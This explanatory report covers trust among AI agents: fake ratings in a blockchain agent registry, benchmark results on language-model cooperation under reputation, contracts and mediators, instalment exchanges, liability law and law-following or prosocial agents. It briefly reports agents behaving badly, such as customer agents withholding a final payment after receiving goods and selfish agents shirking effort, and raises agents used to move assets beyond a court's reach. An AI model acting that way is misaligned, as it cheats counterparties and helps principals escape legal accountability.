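ERC-8004, a public registry for AI agents, opened on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026 and soon spread to others. Anyone can register an agent, and clients can post ratings of it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. By then the registry had over 170,000 agents and 150,000 ratings.

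| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a valid registration file and at least one service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers that appear to be coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid ratings once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The registry does not let owners rate their own agents, but an owner can get around this by using another address. Few ratings came with evidence that the reviewer had ever dealt with the agent. Xiong and colleagues conclude that agents could not rely on the registry, as it stood, to decide whom to trust.

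Linking identities to verified principals would help with fake praise as well as renaming. Reid and colleagues point out that a reputation system could then disregard many endorsements that all come from one principal. Without such a link, an agent can give more weight to reports from agents it already trusts. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* cites Cheng and Friedman's proof that no reputation score that treats all participants alike can resist fake identities, while some scores that treat them differently can.

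### Comparing repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

In their benchmark CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues tested whether language models cooperate where the theory allows it. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash, counting Gemini with and without reasoning as two models. They told every model to maximise its own points.

The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma with the dataset swap's payoffs, a three-player Public Goods game, the Traveler's Dilemma, and the Trust Game. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each gain by slightly undercutting the other. In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

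The researchers added one of four mechanisms to each game:

- **Repetition:** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and see what everyone did in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** Players change partners every round but see each new partner's recent record. A fuller version also shows the records of the partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** Players propose mediators and vote on them. Each then decides whether to delegate its move to the winner.
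- **Contracts:** Players propose and vote on payments for each action. The winning contract takes effect only if everyone signs.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that score best.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection for higher payoffs |
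|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller records | 23% | Not tested |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | Not tested |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Selection for higher payoffs eliminates the little cooperation that occurs without a mechanism, but makes cooperation almost universal under repetition, mediation and contracts. This is encouraging, since principals will presumably prefer agents that earn more. However, the simulation was limited to these six models, none of which was built to exploit a mechanism.

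In most games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time. The exceptions were mediators in Public Goods and contracts in the Trust Game. All players then signed the winning contract even more often. Delegation was less reliable, because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did not consistently hand their moves to the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best move but still chose at random, to "stay unpredictable".

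The proposals were mostly sound. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. Cooperating was at least as good as defecting, whatever the other players did, under 94% of the proposed contracts in Public Goods and 81% in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Contracts did best partly because their enforcement was perfect. Once everyone had signed, the software recorded every move and payments were automatic, so no player could fail to pay. The 80% is therefore weak evidence of how contracts would perform with weaker enforcement. Repetition needs no enforcement, though here the records were perfect and players could not change their names.

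### Why reputation did so badly

In theory, reputation can sustain cooperation as well as repetition can. Under one such rule, every player starts as "good" and becomes "bad" if it defects against a good player. Players cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones, and defecting against a bad partner does not make a player bad. To apply the rule, a player has to know whom its partner defected against.

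The models did slightly worse when they had this information. Their behaviour also gave partners little reason to build a good record, because they cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected.

In Prisoner's Dilemma tests with reputation, the models tended to cooperate more when another round was less likely, although a shorter future should make cheating more attractive. They also tended to cooperate more when they saw fewer past rounds. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may handle long histories badly.

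Other designs may work better. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) cites studies in which gossip between agents, or filters that adapt to noisy feedback, stabilised cooperation. CoopEval let each model decide what counted as good behaviour, so a system with a stated norm might also get different results.

### Splitting the exchange into instalments

A cannot tell how much it can safely risk from a reputation alone, even a good one. *AgentValve* (2026) warns that a buyer that bases a payment decision directly on a reputation score may put any amount at risk. A can limit its loss by exchanging a little at a time.

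Suppose A and B split their datasets into ten equal parts and each send one part per step. Sending a part lowers the sender's score by 0.1 points and raises the receiver's by 0.2. If B sends nothing at the first step, A stops and ends with 0.9 points, instead of the 0 it would have had after sending its whole dataset at once. B ends with 1.2 points instead of 3, so it does worse than if it had completed the swap, which would have left it with 2.

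A is still exposed at the last step, because B has nothing more to lose by holding back. If B holds back only at that step, it ends with 2.1 and A with 1.8. The customers running on GPT-5.6 Sol similarly withheld the final payment after receiving all their goods.

Even a loss of 0.2 points can undo the whole exchange. If A expects B to hold back at step ten, A will hold back too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to step one, as it does when the agents know which round is the last. The agents can prevent this if they expect to deal with each other again, or if each posts a deposit that covers one instalment. If holding back is always detected, the deposit has to exceed only 0.1 points, compared with 1 point for the whole swap.

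Smaller instalments reduce the risk but increase the total fees. If each agent loses 0.01 points in fees per step, it loses 0.1 points over ten steps but 1 point over a hundred, which is all it stood to gain.

Some things also cannot be split into parts of equal value. A password is useless until it is complete, so its last character carries nearly all the value. Even when something can be split, as a dataset can, A has to check each part as it arrives, because B could send worthless files.

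### Holding the principal liable

A court can take assets that nobody placed in escrow, so legal liability can deter breaches that collateral does not cover. But this works only if the court recognises the agents' agreement as a contract and can hold someone liable for breaking it.

The law on automated contracts predates today's AI agents. According to a United Nations document, a 2005 convention expressly recognised automated contracting, and some countries' laws had done so well before. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions.

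In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted rules that cover AI systems whose output is unpredictable. UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* is a template that countries can enact, and has no legal force until they do. Its main rules are:

- A contract is not invalid just because no human reviewed it.
- Its terms can be in computer code, and can depend on a data source that changes.
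- What an automated system does counts as the act of the person who uses it for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure.
- This remains true if the outcome was unexpected.

B's principal therefore could not disown the swap just because it had not expected B to agree. An optional rule makes an exception for obvious errors. For example, A could not rely on a mistaken offer by B to add a million euros to its dataset if B's principal could not reasonably have expected the offer and A knew or should have known that.

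These rules determine whose act it was, but not what that person owes. UNCITRAL's guide to the law describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own, and leaves liability to other law.

People can trust an agent's word only if some rule holds principals to the contracts their agents make. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) points out that nobody could rely on agents if principals could keep the profitable contracts and disown the rest. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), principals trying to escape liability usually argue that the agent was never theirs or that it exceeded its authority. The second argument may be hard to settle when an AI agent has broad instructions. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a survey, reports the legal scholar Noam Kolt's concern that the limits of such an agent's authority can be unclear.

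Several proposals address who should pay. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) considers liability for the companies that design, deploy and supervise agents. The survey also describes a proposal for strict liability, under which an injured party would not have to prove that anyone was careless. But a task may pass through agents from several companies, and Srinivasan (2026) objects that the emerging liability rules assume a single agent.

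Identifying the agent is difficult too. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, note that AI agents can copy themselves, merge and vanish, and that one "agent" is often several instances built on different models. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) proposes a new kind of company, the A-corp, which AIs would run and humans would own. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and its owners would have to be publicly recorded. A court could then seize its assets without working out which copy had acted. The threat of seizure would deter little if the A-corp owned almost nothing, so the law might also have to require minimum capital.

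Even a clear right to compensation is worth little when the sums are small. If a breach costs A 50 euros and a lawsuit costs 2,000, A will not sue, and B's principal knows this.

### Training agents to follow the law

A principal might also use its agent to escape a judgment, for example by having it move money beyond the court's reach. O'Keefe and others have therefore proposed "law-following AI", which *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes as agents that developers design to refuse illegal actions even when those actions serve their principals. If A knew that B was such an agent, it could count on B not to hide assets or deceive a court.

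One objection is that the law does not currently apply to AI agents, because its duties fall on persons. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) compares telling an AI to follow the law with telling a cow to follow it. The proposed answer is to give AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons.

Breaking a contract is usually not a crime. Courts often just order the party in breach to pay compensation, so a law-following B might withhold its dataset and pay. The payment would still protect A if it covered A's loss. Developers could also train agents to keep contracts, but a strict rule would prevent useful breaches, where B compensates A in full and takes a much better offer.

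A also has to verify that B is a law-following agent, which is as hard as verifying any other commitment hidden inside a model.

### Agents that value the other side's gains

Law and contracts both depend on rules, and Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that rules alone cannot secure the best outcome in open-ended settings. Suppose A needs the newest data in some weeks and the most complete data in others. B can tell which A needs, but the contract's terms can depend only on whether a file arrived, so a selfish B sends whichever file is cheaper.

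The paper proves that when a contract cannot distinguish such cases, selfish agents fall short of the best total under any available rule. This follows almost directly from its assumption that every available rule leaves some cases where the best outcome is not an equilibrium. The paper states that the result does not apply if contracts can cover every relevant case. Repeated dealing can reduce this shortfall, since A can stop trading with B because of unsuitable data without proving anything to a court.

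Huang and colleagues propose prosocial agents, which value the group's total payoff as well as their own. An agent maximises

its own payoff + λ × everyone's total payoff

In the dataset swap, sending lowers an agent's own score by 1 point and raises the total by 1, so the agent prefers to send if λ is above 1.

The paper tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, in a Prisoner's Dilemma where players also chose how much effort to put in. Contracts could cover whether a player cooperated but not its effort. The table shows the average score on the paper's measure of efficiency, where 100% is the best possible outcome for the group.

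| What the prompt told the models | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | 0% | 10% | 39% |
| Neither instruction | 9% | 89% | 87% |
| Maximise the group's payoff | 99.5% | 100% | 99.9% |

Under enforced contracts, the selfish agents cooperated 82% of the time but often made little effort. When effort was not part of the game, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents under enforced contracts shrank from 60 percentage points to 16, which was not statistically significant.

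The bottom row is unsurprising, since those agents were instructed to do what the measure rewards. The middle row is more informative because the models had no instruction to be selfish or prosocial, yet they did as well under a contract they knew nobody would enforce as under an enforced one. An agreement can apparently work as a norm for agents whose principals have not told them to put their own payoff first.

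However, a principal can easily give that instruction, and prosocial agents are easy to exploit. An agent that cares only about the total would send its dataset even if it knew that B would hold back, because sending raises the total from 2 points to 3. It would get nothing and B would get all 3. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can make cooperation collapse, and suggest that agents check each other for prosociality before working together. A would then need evidence of B's values, which is harder to get than evidence of B's deposit.
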